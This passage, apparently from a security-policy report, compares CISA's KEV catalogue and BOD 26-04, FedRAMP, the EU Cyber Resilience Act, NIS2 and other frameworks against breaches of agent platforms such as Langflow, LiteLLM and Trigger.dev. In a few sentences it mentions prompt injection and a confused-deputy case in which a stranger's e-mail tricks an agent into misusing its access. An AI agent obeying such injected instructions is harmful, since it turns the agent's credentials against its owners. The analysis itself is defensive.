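The delay was longer in the other two cases with known dates. CISA listed n8n's expression flaw about eight weeks after the first reported attacks, and Langflow's cross-site flaw at least a month after researchers accused MuddyWater of using it. The delay for LiteLLM can't be calculated because no details of the attacks behind the listing were public, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

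The deadlines aren't binding outside the federal government, and many operators seem to ignore them. GCVE (2025) includes data from Shadowserver's decoys, which still received 32 connections aimed at the first Langflow flaw on 22 July 2026, almost 14 months after the federal deadline. Clark's account of the JADEPUFFER attack, published that month, shows that at least one attacker still thought the flaw worth using, though the decoy connections may have come from old tools that attackers left running. CISA's entry for the flaw once listed its use in ransomware attacks as "unknown" and now lists it as "known". The timing suggests that Clark's report prompted the change, but the entry doesn't give a reason.

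Database entries can also differ on which version is safe. For the March 2026 flaw, the CVE record lists every Langflow version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable. NVD's machine-readable data, as reproduced by GCVE, ends the vulnerable range at 1.8.2, and CISA's link to the fix also leads to 1.8.2. A scanner that uses NVD's data would therefore pass some versions that the CVE record lists as vulnerable. Operators should treat every version before 1.9.0 as vulnerable.

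### The directive of June 2026

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued BOD 26-04, which revokes two earlier directives, according to ExecutiveGov. CISA (2026) says AI may further shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. For each flaw, agencies must now consider whether the affected machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control of the machine.

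If a flaw meets all four conditions in their most serious form, the agency has three days to repair it and must check whether an intruder has already broken in. CISA rated the March 2026 Langflow flaw as automatable and as giving an attacker total control, so the new rule would have moved the deadline for public servers from 8 April to 28 March. That is still ten days after the first attack, and seven of those days passed before CISA listed the flaw. Shortening the repair time further would achieve little unless CISA also listed flaws sooner.

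Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new timelines, but CISA was already using them in the catalogue by August. According to NVD, CISA gave agencies three days that month to deal with the later Langflow flaw and referred them to its requirements for checking for intruders.

For an agent platform, that check matters more than the shorter deadline. The attacker was copying environment variables from Sysdig's Langflow decoy about 25 hours after the advisory, and a patch installed on the third day doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already stolen. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington & Burling, sets out CISA's suggested schedule. Within two hours of a listing, an agency determines whether the three-day rule applies. Within a day, it saves evidence, including the contents of the machine's memory, and then installs the patch. It spends the second day looking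 for signs of access to accounts and data, movement to other systems, and hidden ways back in. It produces a report by the end of the third day.

The steps that Inside Privacy lists don't include replacing the platform's credentials, although an agency that found an intruder would presumably do so. The public advice on LiteLLM's flaw has a similar gap. According to Help Net Security, operators who couldn't upgrade were told to block the vulnerable functions, restrict network access and replace the stored credentials. But an operator who upgraded a week after an intruder had copied the keys also needed to replace them. Investigators should also handle the saved memory carefully because it may contain working credentials. Wiz's decoys showed that LiteLLM's administrator key can be read from the running program.

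In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule that every organisation should follow. It also points out that the guidance doesn't deal with flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or with flaws that have no patch. The first omission is more serious for agent platforms because, judging by the dates above, attackers normally use their flaws before CISA lists them.

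### What the catalogue leaves out

In *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*, Baines argues that CISA listed the less dangerous of two n8n flaws. CISA had included the expression flaw but not the form flaw, CVE-2026-21858, despite what Baines considers strong evidence that the form flaw was being exploited. Baines says more than 14,000 n8n servers were still vulnerable. Baines's employer, VulnCheck, sells its own data on exploited flaws, so it benefits from showing gaps in CISA's free catalogue.

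The version numbers support Baines, though. According to NVD, n8n 1.120.4 fixes the expression flaw, so an agency that installed it had done what the listing required. But n8n didn't fix the form flaw until 1.121.0. The agency could therefore have met its deadline and still been running a server where a stranger might be able to read files, including the encryption key.

CISA's catalogue has other omissions because it can list only what somebody has recognised as a flaw and given a CVE. AWS didn't regard AgentCore's broad default role as a vulnerability, and Langflow describes running its users' code as expected behaviour. A successful prompt injection against the shop's mail agent usually has no CVE, because no particular version of the software is at fault. Flaws in hosted services seldom get one either, since customers have nothing to patch.

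### Suppliers to the US government

CISA's directive applies to systems that agencies use or that others run for them. It doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies have to review their contracts and may write the same deadlines into them.

FedRAMP is the government programme that certifies cloud services for federal customers, using controls from NIST's catalogue. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new rules on handling flaws mandatory in June 2027, but after CISA's directive it brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers that miss the deadline can keep their certificates until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, with notice to all agencies, and after that FedRAMP will revoke them. FedRAMP is stricter than CISA in requiring a provider to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. A provider may respond by cutting off access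 from the internet while it works on a full repair. Only hosted agent platforms that hold a FedRAMP certificate have to follow these rules.

From 2022 to January 2026, the White House budget office required federal agencies to get signed statements from software suppliers that they followed practices taken from the SSDF. It then withdrew the requirement and left each agency to decide what assurance it wants. The requirement did not cover free open-source software that an agency downloaded itself, which is how many people get Langflow and LiteLLM.

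### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is the first of these frameworks to put duties on the makers of ordinary commercial software, whoever their customers are. It took effect in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents that affect those products. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. They include secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access, an SBOM and free security updates.

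A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but there is no fixed number of hours for doing so. The article on fines applies only from December 2027, so the reporting duty can't be enforced with fines under the Act for its first 15 months.

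Free and open-source software is outside the Act unless somebody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. This test is hard to apply to agent platforms because many have a free edition and a paid one from the same company. The paid edition of LiteLLM is fairly clearly a commercial product. The free edition could also count as one if the company uses it to win paying customers, depending on how regulators interpret the test. n8n publishes its source code, but its licence restricts commercial use, so it probably doesn't qualify as open source under the Act. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects without selling them have lighter duties and don't face fines.

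Hosted services are mostly outside the Act as well. It covers a manufacturer's servers when a product can't perform one of its functions without them, as when a phone app depends on its maker's server. A service that customers use only over the internet isn't a product under the Act. Trigger.dev is hard to classify because its customers install a software kit that works with its servers, and a lawyer could argue that the servers are part of that product.

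LiteLLM's October release came six weeks after the reporting duty began and fits the Act's definition of a severe incident, which includes putting malicious code into a product. If LiteLLM counts as the product's manufacturer, the early warning was due by about 13:00 UTC on 22 October, a day after LiteLLM learned of the release. By Martin's timeline, a warning sent at the deadline would have come almost 21 hours after the first known misuse of a stolen credential. LiteLLM's public warnings came sooner, and Jensen and Wang published a nearly complete account about 56 hours after the discovery, within the 72 hours the Act allows for the confidential version.

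### NIS2

NIS2 is an EU directive that regulates organisations rather than products. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing, and member states apply it through their own laws. These organisations must manage security risks, including those from their suppliers, and report significant incidents in stages, within 24 hours, 72 hours and a month.

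The directive can therefore apply to an agent platform directly, since a hosted platform may count as a cloud provider, or through a customer, such as a hospital that installs n8n and has to consider the risk it brings. NIS2 requires access control and secure handling of suppliers in general terms. A competent security team would take these to include stored credentials, but a regulator would have more trouble showing that a particular token was too broad. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover are generally exempt, which probably excludes many young vendors of agent tools. The shop would probably be exempt at any size, because NIS2 covers online marketplaces but not retailers that sell their own goods.

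The table puts the four questions to each framework.

| Framework | Applies to agent platforms? | Addresses stored credentials? | Governs run time? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA | Yes, to each release | No | No | Nobody |
| SSDF | Yes, to the developer | Mainly the developer's own | Only through design and default settings | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| SBOMs | Yes | Hardly | No | Manufacturers in the EU market, from December 2027 |
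| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody |
| NIST's control catalogue and AI overlays | Yes | Yes | Yes | US federal agencies |
| KEV and BOD 26-04 | Only where a listed or recognised flaw exists | Only through the check for intruders | No | US federal civilian agencies |
| FedRAMP | Hosted platforms that want a certificate | Yes | Yes | Certified providers |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial products, and few hosted services | Indirectly, by requiring protection from unauthorised access | Partly | Manufacturers |
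| NIS2 | Larger cloud providers, and covered customers | In general terms | In general terms | Covered organisations |

The frameworks that cover credentials in detail are either voluntary for most companies or binding only on the US government and its cloud suppliers. The broadest binding law, the Cyber Resilience Act, so far requires only reports.

### Three cases

The Langflow flaw of March 2026, LiteLLM's October release and the Trigger.dev breach differ in who made the mistake and who could have repaired it. Langflow's operators had to install an update, LiteLLM's customers had to find and remove one, and Trigger.dev's customers could only replace their credentials. Except where noted, the table covers the case where each framework applied and people followed it.

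| Framework | Langflow flaw, March 2026 | LiteLLM release, October 2026 | Trigger.dev breach, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA | Proof of origin, which a vulnerable version could also have. No effect | Proof of origin and reviewed changes. Might have revealed that somebody had disabled the rules | Nothing on stored variables. No effect |
| SSDF | A search for flaws like the one from 2025. Might well have prevented it | Narrow access to code for every tool. Would probably have prevented it | Secure design and testing. Impossible to judge, because the cause isn't public |
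| SBOMs | A list of components. Would have revealed forgotten copies of Langflow | The same. Would have revealed which machines had version 1.107.0 | Nothing on stored variables. No effect |
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Isolation for code that the platform runs. Would have limited the loss | Narrow credentials for agents. Would probably have prevented it | Narrow, short-lived credentials. Would have limited the loss |
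| NIST's control catalogue | Least privilege and restricted connections. Would have limited the loss on federal systems | The same | Plans for replacing credentials. Would have limited the loss for a federal customer |
| KEV and BOD 26-04 | Repair by 8 April, or 28 March under the new rule. Too late to prevent the first attacks, but would have limited later ones | Nothing, unless CISA listed the release as a flaw | Nothing |
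| FedRAMP | Fast repair by any certified service that ran Langflow. Would have limited the loss | A response to the malicious component. Would have limited the loss | Nothing without a certificate |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Nothing, because the reporting duty had not begun | A report within 24 hours, if LiteLLM is a manufacturer. Would have told the authorities, but possibly after the first misuse | Probably nothing |
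| NIS2 | Risk management by covered operators. Might have limited the loss | The same, plus a report from covered customers that suffered a significant incident | A report within 24 hours, if Trigger.dev is large enough. Would have told the authorities |

The Trigger.dev column is the weakest, partly because Allam disclosed so little. Trigger.dev is also the case in which customers did nothing that would count as a mistake under most of these frameworks, since they followed the platform's instructions on where to store environment variables.

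### Whether the existing frameworks are enough

One argument that the existing frameworks suffice is that each known cause in the table broke an old rule. LiteLLM didn't revoke a key it knew had leaked, and gave an experimental tool its owner's token. Langflow ran a stranger's code a year after fixing a very similar flaw. NIST's guidance already covered both mistakes, and a new standard for agents would not have helped a company that wasn't following the old ones. More standards could even do harm if small projects spent their time on paperwork instead of repairs. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule in October to ship fixes faster.

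The opposite view is that these frameworks describe components but not the authority those components hold. Two installations of the same builder can have identical SBOMs, provenance and patches while one holds a virtual key limited to $20 of spending a day and the other holds the gateway's administrator key. An auditor who looked only at the software would rate them the same. A confused deputy is even harder to detect this way, because every component may be working as its developer intended when a stranger's e-mail tricks the agent into misusing its access.

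The second view is right about SLSA, SBOMs and the KEV catalogue but wrong about NIST's control catalogue, which requires agencies to decide what access each program needs. The ideas therefore exist, but most companies are not obliged to use them and lack a common format for recording what a credential allows. The first view is better on the causes of the LiteLLM and Langflow cases but less useful on the size of the loss, which depended on what each customer had stored.

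A record of authority would not always shorten the clean-up. After the October attack, Jensen and Wang traced every token they believed the attacker could have reached, but LiteLLM still decided to revoke every token for all its internal systems and suppliers. A company that has just discovered one forgotten key has good reason to doubt its list. The record would be more useful before an attack. In this case, somebody could have noticed from it that an experimental tool held the owner's token.

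Until a law requires any of this, customers can ask for it in contracts, as US agencies are starting to do with CISA's deadlines. The shop could require a hosted platform to notify it within an hour or two if the shop's stored credentials may have leaked. The attacker needed less than five hours in October, so a 24-hour deadline, like the one EU law sets for telling the authorities, would be too long.
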